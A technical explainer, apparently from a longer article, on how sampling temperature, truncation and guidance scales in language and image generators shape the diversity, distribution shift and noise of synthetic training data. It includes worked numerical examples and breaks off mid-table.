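# Sampling temperature and synthetic training data: diversity, distribution shift and noise

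## How sampling temperature works and how generated text becomes training data

Synthetic training data is text, images or other examples generated by a machine-learning model and used to train that model or another one. Developers use it mainly because human-written examples are expensive to collect. The model that produces the examples is called the generator, or the teacher when it is stronger than the model that learns from it. The model that learns is called the student.

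A language model picks its output partly at random, and the sampling temperature, written T, controls how random the picks are. Image generators have a comparable control, the guidance scale. At a low temperature, text is predictable and usually correct but has many near-repeats, and raising the temperature adds both variety and mistakes. Researchers disagree about the right setting when the output will train a student model. Some advise a temperature of 1 or below, others want more randomness, and a third group thinks temperature is the wrong setting to adjust.

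### From logits to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a current model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them, often more than a hundred thousand. Given the text so far, the model computes a score z_v, called a logit, for every token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

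Temperature comes in just before the softmax, as a number that divides every logit:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution, p. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out, the same result follows from the probabilities alone, without the logits. Raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale so that the results sum to 1:

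p_T(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/T)

The two versions agree because log p(v) differs from z_v only by a constant, and the constant cancels.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so they become 0.49, 0.04, 0.0064 and 0.0004. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5368, gives the first column of figures below. At T = 2 the power is one half, so the calculation uses square roots.

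| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Temperature changes how far apart the tokens' probabilities are but never their order. A is 35 times as likely as D at T = 1, about 1,200 times at T = 0.5 and only 6 times at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the most likely token is chosen every time, which is called greedy decoding. As T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely.

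The usual measure of this spread is entropy, the average surprise of a draw. In the example it is 0.48 bits at T = 0.5, 1.23 bits at T = 1 and 1.74 bits at T = 2, against a maximum of 2 bits for four equally likely tokens. Next-token entropy always rises with temperature, unless all the logits are equal and there is nothing to flatten. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof. In terms of T, their result is that entropy H (in natural-log units) changes at the rate

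dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

where Var(z) is the variance of the logit of a randomly drawn token. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the logits do not differ. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, proves the same for collision entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy that depends on how often two independent draws give the same token.

Mattei and Loureiro also discuss a result that favors using temperature. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the model's original distribution, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Temperature therefore adds a fixed amount of randomness to a next-token choice with the smallest possible departure from the model. The guarantee covers only a single choice, though, not the long sequence of choices that makes up a text.

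### The tail

A four-token vocabulary hides the main danger of high temperatures. Take a case closer to practice. The model is nearly sure of the next token and gives it a probability of 0.995. The other 0.005 is spread over 50,000 tokens, at 0.0000001 each. None of these has a serious chance by itself. Together they form the tail, and this is what temperature does to them:

| Temperature | Chance of the expected token | Chance of some tail token |
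|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.2 | 93% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 2 | 6% | 94% |

At T = 2, the weight of each tail token rises about 3,000-fold, from 0.0000001 to its square root, about 0.0003, while the weight of the one sensible token stays at about 1.0. Fifty thousand tail tokens now have a combined weight of 15.8. Even the small increase from T = 1.2 to T = 1.5 raises the share of stray tokens in this example from one in fifteen to one in two.

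In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) identified this problem in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, even without raising the temperature. Plain sampling at T = 1 produced incoherent text, which they blamed on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that were each improbable but together were sampled too often.

Real tails are less even than the one in the example, so the temperature at which text degrades differs between models. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. From the lowest temperature to the highest, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points, and the other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while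 Hermes-3-8B, which has the same base model but different later training, lost 19. Vendors' usual defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, mostly below the range where accuracy drops sharply, although Llama-3.1-8B had already lost 8 points by T = 1. The same temperature can therefore cause different amounts of damage in experiments that use different generators.

### How errors build up over a text

Training examples run to hundreds of tokens, and one bad draw can spoil a whole example. If each token independently has a chance e of derailing the text, then a text of n tokens has no derailing token with probability (1 − e)^n. At n = 200, about 18% of texts contain a derailing token if e is 0.1%, and about 63% do if e is 0.5%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task can get before the chance of finishing it without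 error falls to a given level. That chance falls to 50% at about 690 tokens with an error rate of 0.1%, and at about 140 tokens with an error rate of 0.5%.

The independence assumption is convenient but false. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it overstates how easily long texts go wrong. They say most tokens follow from grammar and from what the text has already established. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens depended on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest. An error on an ordinary token, such as a clumsy synonym, does no lasting harm. They acknowledge that they have not fitted this model to data, but the basic point holds. Not every tail token derails a text, and e in the formula should count only those that do.

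Errors also compound, because a mistaken token becomes part of the context from which the model computes every later probability. This problem, known as exposure bias, arises because the model is trained on text written by people but generates from its own output. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows that a per-token check can easily miss the effect. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text on average per token, correlated almost perfectly with the model's average error per step (0.9997) but only weakly with a measure of accumulated error (0.40).

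Sinha and colleagues tested the dependence directly. They gave models a dictionary of words with number values and asked for a running total, one word per turn. They then altered the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. The task is arithmetic, and accuracy fell over successive turns in much the same way regardless of sampling temperature, so the work is evidence about how errors spread after they occur, not about how temperature causes them.

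Failure at high temperature looks much like derailing. In the six fragile models that La Rosa found, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 did not increase the share of wrong answers, but it increased the share of outputs that hit the length limit or never gave an answer by 26 to 78 percentage points. A language model labelled a sample of these outputs without being given their temperature. It classed every runaway Llama-3.1 text at 1.3 as degenerate, while those that hit the limit at 0.7 were coherent but long.

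### Tempering tokens and tempering texts

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but it does not necessarily do the same for whole texts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call a version of the opposite assumption a common misconception and prove it wrong. To temper whole texts, one would raise the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T and rescale once over all possible texts, but there are far too many texts to do this. Ordinary sampling rescales at every token instead, and *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that this difference is enough to produce a different distribution.

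A small example shows how tempering whole texts differs from tempering token by token. Suppose a model writes two-word texts. With probability 0.4 the first word is "yes", and the same second word always follows. With probability 0.6 the first word is "no", and three second words are equally likely. The four possible texts therefore have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. At T = 2, tempering whole texts evens these out to 0.32 for the "yes" text and 0.23 for each of the others. Tempering token by token gives 0.45 and 0.18 instead, so the most likely text becomes more likely at a higher temperature. This happens because tempering the first word moves 0.4 and 0.6 closer together, regardless of how many continuations each word has. At T = 0.5, whole-text tempering raises the probability of the "yes" text to 0.57, while token-level tempering lowers it to 0.31.

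Raising the temperature is only guaranteed to make the next token more random, not the whole text. In this example, raising T from 1 to 2 increases the entropy of the first word but lowers the entropy of the whole text from 1.92 bits to 1.87. Mattei and Loureiro constructed a similar two-token counterexample and left open whether the effect matters in real language models, where it may well be small.

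Text also varies because different contexts lead to different words. Srivastava measured the next-token probabilities of a small Qwen model at 200 places in four books, at a temperature of 0.1. The average level of repetition at a single place corresponded to 0.14 bits of collision entropy, which is close to no randomness. Pooled over the 200 places, the figure was 5.65 bits, so nearly all the variety came from differences between contexts.

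### Truncation, and why its order matters

The standard way to avoid sampling from the tail is truncation, in which the software discards improbable tokens before it draws. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both methods, the software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

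Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p because no single k in top-k sampling suits every context. After "the capital of France is", only one token should be kept, but a k of 50 keeps 49 others. At the start of a story, hundreds of words would be reasonable, and a k of 50 excludes most of them. The set of tokens that top-p keeps shrinks when the model is more certain and grows when it is less certain. The drawback of truncation is that it always lowers next-token entropy. In Srivastava's example, keeping 20 of 100 equally likely tokens lowers it by 2.3 bits.

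Most software applies temperature before truncation. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, traced the sequence in vLLM, a widely used program for running models: divide the logits by T, apply top-k, apply top-p to what remains, then draw a token. This order has a large effect on top-p. In the earlier example, the expected token has a probability of 0.995 at T = 1, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps only that token. At T = 2 its probability is only 0.06, and top-p must include about 44,700 tail tokens to reach 0.9. Top-p is then almost useless at the temperature where it is most needed. If top-p came first, it would use the original probabilities and keep only the expected token, so temperature would have no effect.

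Measurements on real models agree with this arithmetic. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens each rule kept in ten models. A top-p of 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. They then selected the tokens at T = 1 and applied temperature last. Judged quality now stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 on a ten-point scale up to T = 3 for two newer rules and for min-p, which keeps tokens at least a certain fraction as likely as the top one. In the default order, quality had fallen to between 1.1 and 1.2. Top-p recovered only partly, because at uncertain points it keeps some unlikely tokens even at T = 1.

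Top-k keeps the same tokens whether temperature is applied before or after truncation, as La Rosa notes, because temperature does not change which tokens rank highest. For the other truncation rules, the order hardly matters at ordinary settings. Reversing it moved accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. At high temperatures the order matters a great deal, so readers of a paper that reports "T = 1.5, top-p 0.9" also need to know which step came first. By default, Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first.

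### From generated text to training data

To create synthetic training data, a developer typically writes a prompt that describes a task and often a label, such as "write a negative review of a restaurant". The generator produces a response at some temperature, with or without truncation. The developer stores the response with its label, repeats this many thousands of times, and may filter out examples that fail a check. The developer then trains the student on the remaining examples and tests it on real data, such as customer reviews. The score on that test is the student's downstream performance, which is the measure to use when judging a choice of temperature.

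*Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt* (Wen and Chaudhuri, 2024) uses a typical dataset of this kind, with 75,000 programming questions and answers generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wen and Chaudhuri fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B, an open model for code, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With a lightweight fine-tuning method, training on 15% of the dataset gave about the same score as training on all of it, so more examples from the same source evidently added little past a certain point. Zhang and colleagues did not use a separate teacher. Each of their models wrote one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and then trained on its own solutions, which nobody had checked for correctness.

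The student learns from the distribution that the sampler produced, which is not quite the generator's own. Standard training rewards the student for giving high probability to the tokens in the data. If the developer sampled at T = 2, which flattens the generator's probabilities, a student with unlimited data and capacity would reproduce those flattened probabilities at T = 1. If the developer also truncated the distribution, the student would learn to give the discarded tokens zero probability.

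Generated training data can go wrong in three ways, which discussions of temperature often conflate. The first is lost variety. A generator asked a thousand times for a negative restaurant review at a low temperature may produce complaints about slow service and cold food nearly every time. Each review is fine on its own, but the student model is never trained on a complaint about noise or a billing error.

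Distribution shift is a difference between how often things occur in the synthetic data and how often they occur in reality. Even if every example is fluent and correctly labelled, the data may contain far too many sarcastic reviews, for example, or hardly any short ones. Any temperature other than 1 moves the text away from the distribution the generator learned. Some shift remains even at a temperature of 1, because the generator's distribution only approximates that of real reviews, and the prompt alters it further.

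Noise means examples that are wrong as training data, such as gibberish, off-task text, or a positive restaurant review labeled "negative". When Zhang and colleagues sampled programs at T = 2 without truncation, about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Wen and Chaudhuri describe a general tradeoff in which higher temperature increases diversity but lowers quality, because the responses may stray from what the model learned.

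Diversity measures how much the examples differ from one another, so it rises both when a generator writes about new subjects and when it writes nonsense. It therefore helps to measure two other things as well: coverage, which is how much of the variety in real data the synthetic set reaches, and precision, which is the share of synthetic examples that fall within the range of real data. A rise in diversity is of little use to a student model if coverage does not rise too.

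### The other temperature in distillation

Training a student to imitate a teacher is called distillation, and the word "temperature" has a second meaning there. When developers can see the teacher's full probabilities, they need not reduce them to one drawn token. They can train the student to match the whole distribution at every position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual loss, which sums over positions a distance between two softened distributions:

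D( softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ) )

In distillation, the temperature τ divides the logits of both the teacher and the student inside the loss. A τ above 1 makes the teacher's preferences among less likely tokens count for more in training. This τ isn't used to sample tokens, so it doesn't change any text. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that τ was common in distillation for image models and early language models, but most methods for large language models leave it at 1.

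The two temperatures also give the student different targets. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are again 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. A student trained on text sampled at T = 2 is trained towards 0.49, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.08. A student trained with τ = 2 inside the loss is trained towards the teacher's original probabilities, because the loss softens the teacher's and student's distributions equally, and the softened distributions match only when the unsoftened ones do.

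If the teacher is available only through a commercial service that returns just text, the second temperature no longer applies, and a developer can set only the sampling temperature. The target at each position becomes the single token the teacher sampled, and the loss becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's output, as *Agentic Large Language Models* shows.

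## The controls that act like temperature in image generators

Some image generators have a literal sampling temperature because they generate images as sequences of tokens. A tokenizer converts each training image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a model learns to predict them much as a language model predicts words. When the model generates an image, temperature acts on the choice of each token just as it does in a language model, and a decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels.

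Low temperatures reduce diversity in image generators, as they do in language models. In *Unleashing Transformers* (2021), a model trained on photographs of faces produced, at very low temperatures, mostly front-facing white men with brown hair against plain backgrounds. The effect of temperature also depends on when it is applied. *DiverseAR* (2025) describes a method that raises the temperature in the early stages of generation, which fix the image's layout, and lowers it in the later stages, which add detail.

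GANs and diffusion models have no next-token logits to divide, so their developers use other controls to trade variety against quality.

### Truncation in GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers, usually drawn from a normal distribution, into an image in one pass. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the BigGAN model, redrew any number beyond a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold made individual images better but the whole set less varied. This "truncation trick" acts on the input numbers rather than on tokens, but like top-k and top-p, it keeps the generator away from unusual outputs.

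### Diffusion, and why plain temperature fails

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step, where noise means random pixel static rather than faulty training examples. During training, the software mixes a random amount of noise into a real image and trains a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes a little of it and repeats, often for 50 to 250 steps. Reversing the sign of the predicted noise and rescaling it gives an estimate of the score, which is the direction of change that would make the noisy image more probable fastest.

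Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, tried two versions of the obvious way to lower the temperature, which is to use less randomness. One scaled down the fresh noise added at each step, and the other divided the network's noise prediction by a temperature. Both gave blurry, smooth images, visibly so at a temperature of 0.98, that were less realistic and less varied.

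### Classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol's alternative was classifier guidance. They trained a separate classifier to recognize the class of a noisy image. At every denoising step they computed which small change to the image would most increase the classifier's probability for the wanted label, such as "corgi". They multiplied that change by a scale and added it to the model's own step. In terms of the predicted noise ε for a noisy image x with label c, the rule is

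ε̃ = ε(x, c) − w σ ∇ log p(c | x)

where σ is the noise level, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image and w is the scale. The intended effect is to multiply the probability of each image by p(c | x)^w. Images that the classifier recognizes easily gain probability, and ambiguous ones lose it.

### Classifier-free guidance

Training an extra classifier on noisy images is a nuisance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed it, and most diffusion generators now use some form of their method. During training they randomly hid the label from the network in a fraction of cases. Fractions of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% was worse. The same network could then predict noise with the label or without it. At each generation step they ran the network both ways and combined the results:

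ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(x, c) − w ε(x)

This equals the conditional prediction plus w times the difference between the conditional and unconditional ones. The difference is the change that the label makes, and guidance exaggerates it. By Bayes' rule, it also plays the part of the classifier gradient, since p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x). The formula therefore aims at the distribution

p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x | c)^(1+w) / p(x)^w

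which is often called the tilted distribution. If every image were equally likely without a label, the denominator would be constant and the result would be ordinary tempering with T = 1/(1 + w). Lower guidance corresponds to higher temperature, and higher guidance to lower temperature.

Without a label, however, some images are more likely than others, so even the ideal version differs from tempering. Suppose the prompt "dog" yields three kinds of picture. The second column below shows the probability of each kind, and the third shows the probability that the implied classifier labels it "dog".

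| Kind of picture | Share without guidance | Probability of "dog" | Share at T = 0.5 | Share at w = 1 | Share at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog filling the frame | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Small dog in a family photo | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Blurry animal | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.004 |

Low temperature and guidance both reduce variety, but they can keep different pictures. A low temperature favors the most common kind of picture, the family photo, while guidance favors the picture most distinctive of the label, even when it is not the most common.

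### Two ways of reporting the scale

Papers report guidance in two conventions that differ by exactly one. In Ho and Salimans's formula, w = 0 means ordinary sampling with the label. Many later papers and programs write the rule as

ε̃ = ε(x) + s (ε(x, c) − ε(x))

where s = 1 + w, so that ordinary sampling has a scale of 1. *Guidance Matters* (2026) uses this version, with scales of 5.5 for Stable Diffusion XL and 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Ho and Salimans would have called these 4.5 and 3.5. The difference is trivial at high settings, but at low ones it is the difference between some guidance and none.

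A guidance scale of 1 corresponds to T = 1, and common settings for text-to-image models are well above 1, which acts like a low temperature. Lowering the scale from 5.5 to 2 undoes most of the sharpening, but the output is still sharper than the model's own distribution. Below 1, the rule mixes in predictions made without the prompt, and at 0 the prompt has no influence. Most of the extra variety below 1 comes from pictures that do not match their labels.

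### Why guidance does not sample the tilted distribution

At each noise level, the guided step follows the score of a tilted distribution. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that the finished images nevertheless do not come from the tilted distribution. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. Adding noise to two distributions and then combining them gives a different result from combining them first and then adding noise, so the targets at successive noise levels do not belong to any single denoising process. Token-by-token tempering fails to temper whole texts for a similar reason.

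The mismatch matters in practice when guidance is strong. In the simplified cases that Chidambaram and colleagues analyzed, stronger guidance pushed samples towards the edge of the range of images that fit the label. If the network's estimates contain any error, strong enough guidance pushes samples outside that range, which would explain the distorted pictures that users get.

Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) showed in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* that the tilted distribution gives the most alignment possible for a given divergence from ordinary conditional sampling. They measured alignment as the average log-probability that the implied classifier gives to the prompt, and divergence as Kullback-Leibler divergence. Along the tilted distribution, each additional unit of alignment adds w units of divergence, so the first gains add almost none and later gains add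 steadily more. Real guidance does worse than this. For the zebra class of DiT-XL/2, an older diffusion model, it produced more divergence than the minimum for its level of alignment at every scale they plotted.

### Measuring quality and variety in images

Researchers score a set of generated images with four standard measures. Two of them use Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by class.

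The Inception Score is exp(average of KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y))), where p(y | x) is a classifier's class probabilities for one image and p(y) is their average over the set. It is high when the classifier assigns each image to one class with high confidence and the set covers many classes. Dhariwal and Nichol point out that it does not measure variety within a class, so a model that memorized a few images of each class could score well.

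The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares generated images with real ones. The software passes both sets through Inception, records the internal features and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^(1/2))

Lower is better. Unrealistic images and missing variety both raise FID, so the number alone does not reveal which of them is to blame.

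Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the real data they cover. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) gives a recent version of these measures, in which a network maps every image to a point in feature space. A ball around each real image extends to its fifth-nearest real neighbor. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside the ball of their nearest real image. Recall swaps the roles of real and generated images and gives the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones.

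### The measured tradeoff

Dhariwal and Nichol's results for a class-conditional model on ImageNet, at 256 × 256 pixels, show the pattern that later work has mostly confirmed:

| Classifier gradient scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.94 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

As the scale increases, precision and Inception Score rise and recall falls. FID is best at intermediate scales. At a scale of 10, nearly 90% of the generated images are realistic, but together they cover only about a third of the real images.

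Ho and Salimans swept w from 0 to 4 for two sizes of image:

| w | Scale (1 + w) | FID, 64 × 64 | Inception Score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | Inception Score, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 54 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 66 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.03 | 93 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.60 | 170 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 5 | 26.22 | 260 | 21.53 | 421 |

The Inception Score was still rising at the strongest guidance setting, while FID was best with very little guidance. For the smaller images, FID was already worse at w = 0.2 (2.04) than with no guidance (1.80). The larger images benefited from guidance up to about w = 0.9, probably because the unguided model had more faults to correct.

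These models are old, and the best guidance scale has since changed. *Read, Allocate, Route* (2026) tested scales from 1 to 8 on JiT-B/8, a recent diffusion model, with 50,000 ImageNet pictures at each setting, and FID was lowest at a scale of 2.9. Guidance was off for a small part of the denoising process, so this figure is not strictly comparable with Ho and Salimans's 1.3. Guidance still reduces diversity in newer models. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) found that, with EDM2-XS at 512 × 512 pixels, it was hard to improve quality through classifier-free guidance without a substantial loss of diversity. Limiting guidance to a short, late part of the process preserved more diversity.

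Token-based image models often use guidance as well as temperature, applying the same formula to the logits, as *Progress by Pieces* (2025) describes. Raising guidance usually has the opposite effect to raising temperature. In *Improving Autoregressive Image Generation through Coarse-to-Fine Token Prediction* (2025), both a higher temperature and lower guidance improved FID, and higher guidance improved the Inception Score. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) says temperature and top-p are rarely used in practice because they can badly damage FID or the match to the prompt. The generator in *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) samples at T = 1 without truncation, but its guidance rises over the course of an image from 1 to between 14 and 22, depending on the model. A temperature of 1 in such a paper therefore does not mean that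 the images have the model's full variety.

The usual pattern has at least one exception. A 1.33-billion-parameter model using the tokenizer described in *FlexTok* (2025) had its best FID with no guidance and no top-k truncation. The suggested cause is the order in which the tokenizer arranges the image's information, but that remains a guess.

For current text-to-image models, the evidence is more about variety than FID. Metzer and colleagues generated pictures with FLUX.2 Klein-base 4B at several scales. At a scale of 1, the pictures for each prompt differed widely in layout, light, pose and style. At 6.25, a recommended setting for this model, every picture of a corgi in space showed it in the same pose, on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. But pictures of houses still showed different buildings at a scale of 13. One fixed scale can therefore remove far more variety from some classes of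 a dataset than from others.

Pfrommer and colleagues measured the narrowing on the related FLUX-Klein-9B. They chose prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two versions at a scale of 1, such as a subject facing left or right, and used 512 starting noises for each prompt. As the scale rose, a growing share of pictures showed the version that the model produced when the researchers removed the coarse structure from the starting noise. The other version still appeared at high scales, which is consistent with their mathematical result that the collapse has a limit.

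### One good picture or a good set of pictures

High guidance suits most people who use an image generator, because they want one attractive picture that fits the prompt. Developers also tune their models using scores that favor high guidance. *Guidance Matters* tested HPS v2, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, on Stable Diffusion XL pictures of an astronaut riding a horse. The score rose from 31.5 at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 32.6 at 20, although the picture had begun to degrade. Most of the other measures it tested also rose over this range.

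Scoring pictures one at a time, even perfectly, is a poor way to evaluate a training set, because a thousand copies of the best dog picture would have a higher average score than a thousand different good ones. In the dog example, guidance of w = 3 cuts the family photos from half of the set to about a sixth. Even if every remaining picture were flawless, a classifier would be trained on few small dogs, while real photographs contain many.

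Very low guidance is also a problem, because pictures that do not match their labels add noise to a training set. Dhariwal and Nichol saw this mismatch when they guided a model trained without labels. At a gradient scale of 1, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50%, but the pictures did not look like that class to a human. Larger scales fixed the problem.

The guidance scale with the lowest FID is a reasonable compromise, but it may not be the best one for training. FID combines realism and variety in a fixed way that does not depend on the student. Neither FID nor precision measures whether each image matches its label. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) notes that precision measures the fidelity of samples, not their consistency with the prompt. To find the best scale for a training set, a developer must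 train students on images made at several scales and test them on real photographs.

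## The case for a temperature of one or below

Two arguments support sampling at a temperature of one or below. The first is that a student learns whatever distribution the sampler produces, so the sampler should leave the generator's probabilities unchanged, which means T = 1. The second is that unlikely outputs are more often wrong, so a developer who wants clean labels should sample below 1. Both arguments count against high temperatures, but they conflict below 1, because lowering the temperature also changes the generator's distribution.

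### The fidelity argument

Let s(y) be the probability that the sampler produces a text y, and q(y) the probability that the student gives to the same text. Standard training charges the student a loss of −log q(y) for each text in the data. With unlimited samples, the average loss is

L(q) = −Σ_y s(y) log q(y) = H(s) + KL(s ‖ q)

where H(s) is the entropy of the sampler's distribution and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Nothing the student learns can change H(s). The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when q = s, so a student with enough capacity ends up with exactly the sampler's distribution. At T = 1 without truncation, that is the generator's own distribution, p. At other temperatures, the student learns probabilities that the generator never had.

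Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, work in the other direction, starting from the goal of minimizing the divergence between teacher and student and deriving ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's samples. They conclude that such fine-tuning works to the extent that it transfers the teacher's distribution over whole responses.

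Copying the generator is useful only if its distribution is close to r, the distribution of real data. A student that has learned the distribution s has an average loss of H(r) + KL(r ‖ s) on real data, where the second term is the penalty for a poor match. Suppose the probabilities in the earlier four-token example, 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, are also the real ones. The penalty is then zero for a student trained on data sampled at T = 1, 0.16 bits per token at T = 2, and 0.33 bits at T = 0.5. The penalty is larger at the low temperature in this example because the student gives almost no probability to some tokens that occur in real text.

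If p differs from r, the best temperature may not be 1. For next-token choices, setting the derivative of KL(r ‖ p_T) to zero shows that, at the best T, tokens drawn from the tempered generator have the same average logit as the real tokens in the same contexts. If the generator's tokens have a higher average logit than the real tokens at T = 1, the generator is overconfident, and some temperature above 1 brings it closer to the real data. Ordinary pre-training closes this gap on its own training data because training can rescale all the logits. The argument for T = 1 is therefore strongest when the generator has just learned from the real data in question, and weaker when later training has changed it.

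Machine translation researchers worked through this argument before large language models were common. In a technique called back-translation, they got more training data for a German-to-English system by translating real English sentences into German with a reverse model and training on the resulting pairs. They usually kept only a highly probable translation of each sentence. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) argued that this produces very regular sentences that do not properly cover the real data, and tried sampling from the model's full distribution instead.

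In *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation*, Graça, Kim and colleagues (2019) included the sampler in the cross-entropy loss and derived the condition that synthetic source sentences should follow the same distribution as real ones. Their reverse models did not meet this condition, partly because of label smoothing, a common training technique that gives every word a little probability. Label smoothing had moved roughly 7% of the probability to words outside the 100 most likely.

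They also tested the condition directly by setting aside the human German versions of 4.9 million English sentences and comparing synthetic German with the real German. Without label smoothing, plain sampling matched the real data closely. The final model's perplexity on its training data was 5.17 with sampled German and 5.18 with real German. The model trained on this sampled German also had the lowest held-out perplexity of any trained on synthetic data, as the fidelity argument predicts.

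Yet its translations were worse, scoring 31.3 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) on the 2017 test set. The model trained on the reverse model's top-scoring translations scored 31.9, and one trained on samples that excluded words with a probability below 10% scored 32.1. Matching the real distribution improved the loss, which is the only improvement that follows from the derivation, but training on cleaner data led to higher BLEU scores.

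### The correctness argument

Many training sets pair each text with one label or one right answer. If the generator is usually right, its less likely answers are mostly wrong, and a higher temperature produces more of them.

Suppose a developer asks a generator to label 1,000 customer messages as complaint, praise or question. For 900 plain messages, the right label has a probability of 0.90 and the wrong ones have 0.06 and 0.04. The other 100 messages are sarcastic complaints, for which the generator gives "praise" 0.60, "complaint" 0.30 and "question" 0.10. The expected numbers of wrong labels are:

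| Temperature | Wrong, 900 plain messages | Wrong, 100 sarcastic messages | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| 2 | 287 | 67 | 354 |

The share of wrong labels rises from 9% to 35%. All of the increase comes from the plain messages, where the generator's first choice is right and flattening the distribution takes probability away from it. With the sarcastic messages, the first choice is wrong, so a lower temperature produces more errors. Greedy decoding would label all 100 of them "praise", for a total of 100 wrong labels, more than at T = 0.5. The errors that remain at low temperatures are also consistent, so the student may learn them as a rule.

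The same problem arises when the developer chooses the label first and asks the model for a text to fit it. An unlikely continuation can make a review that was meant to be negative positive, but it will still be labeled negative.

How quickly accuracy falls depends on the generator. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, ran a small pilot with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model they used as a teacher. At each of five temperatures, they drew one answer to each of 143 competition mathematics problems, with no top-p truncation and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

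| Sampling temperature | Teacher's accuracy, averaged over three competitions |
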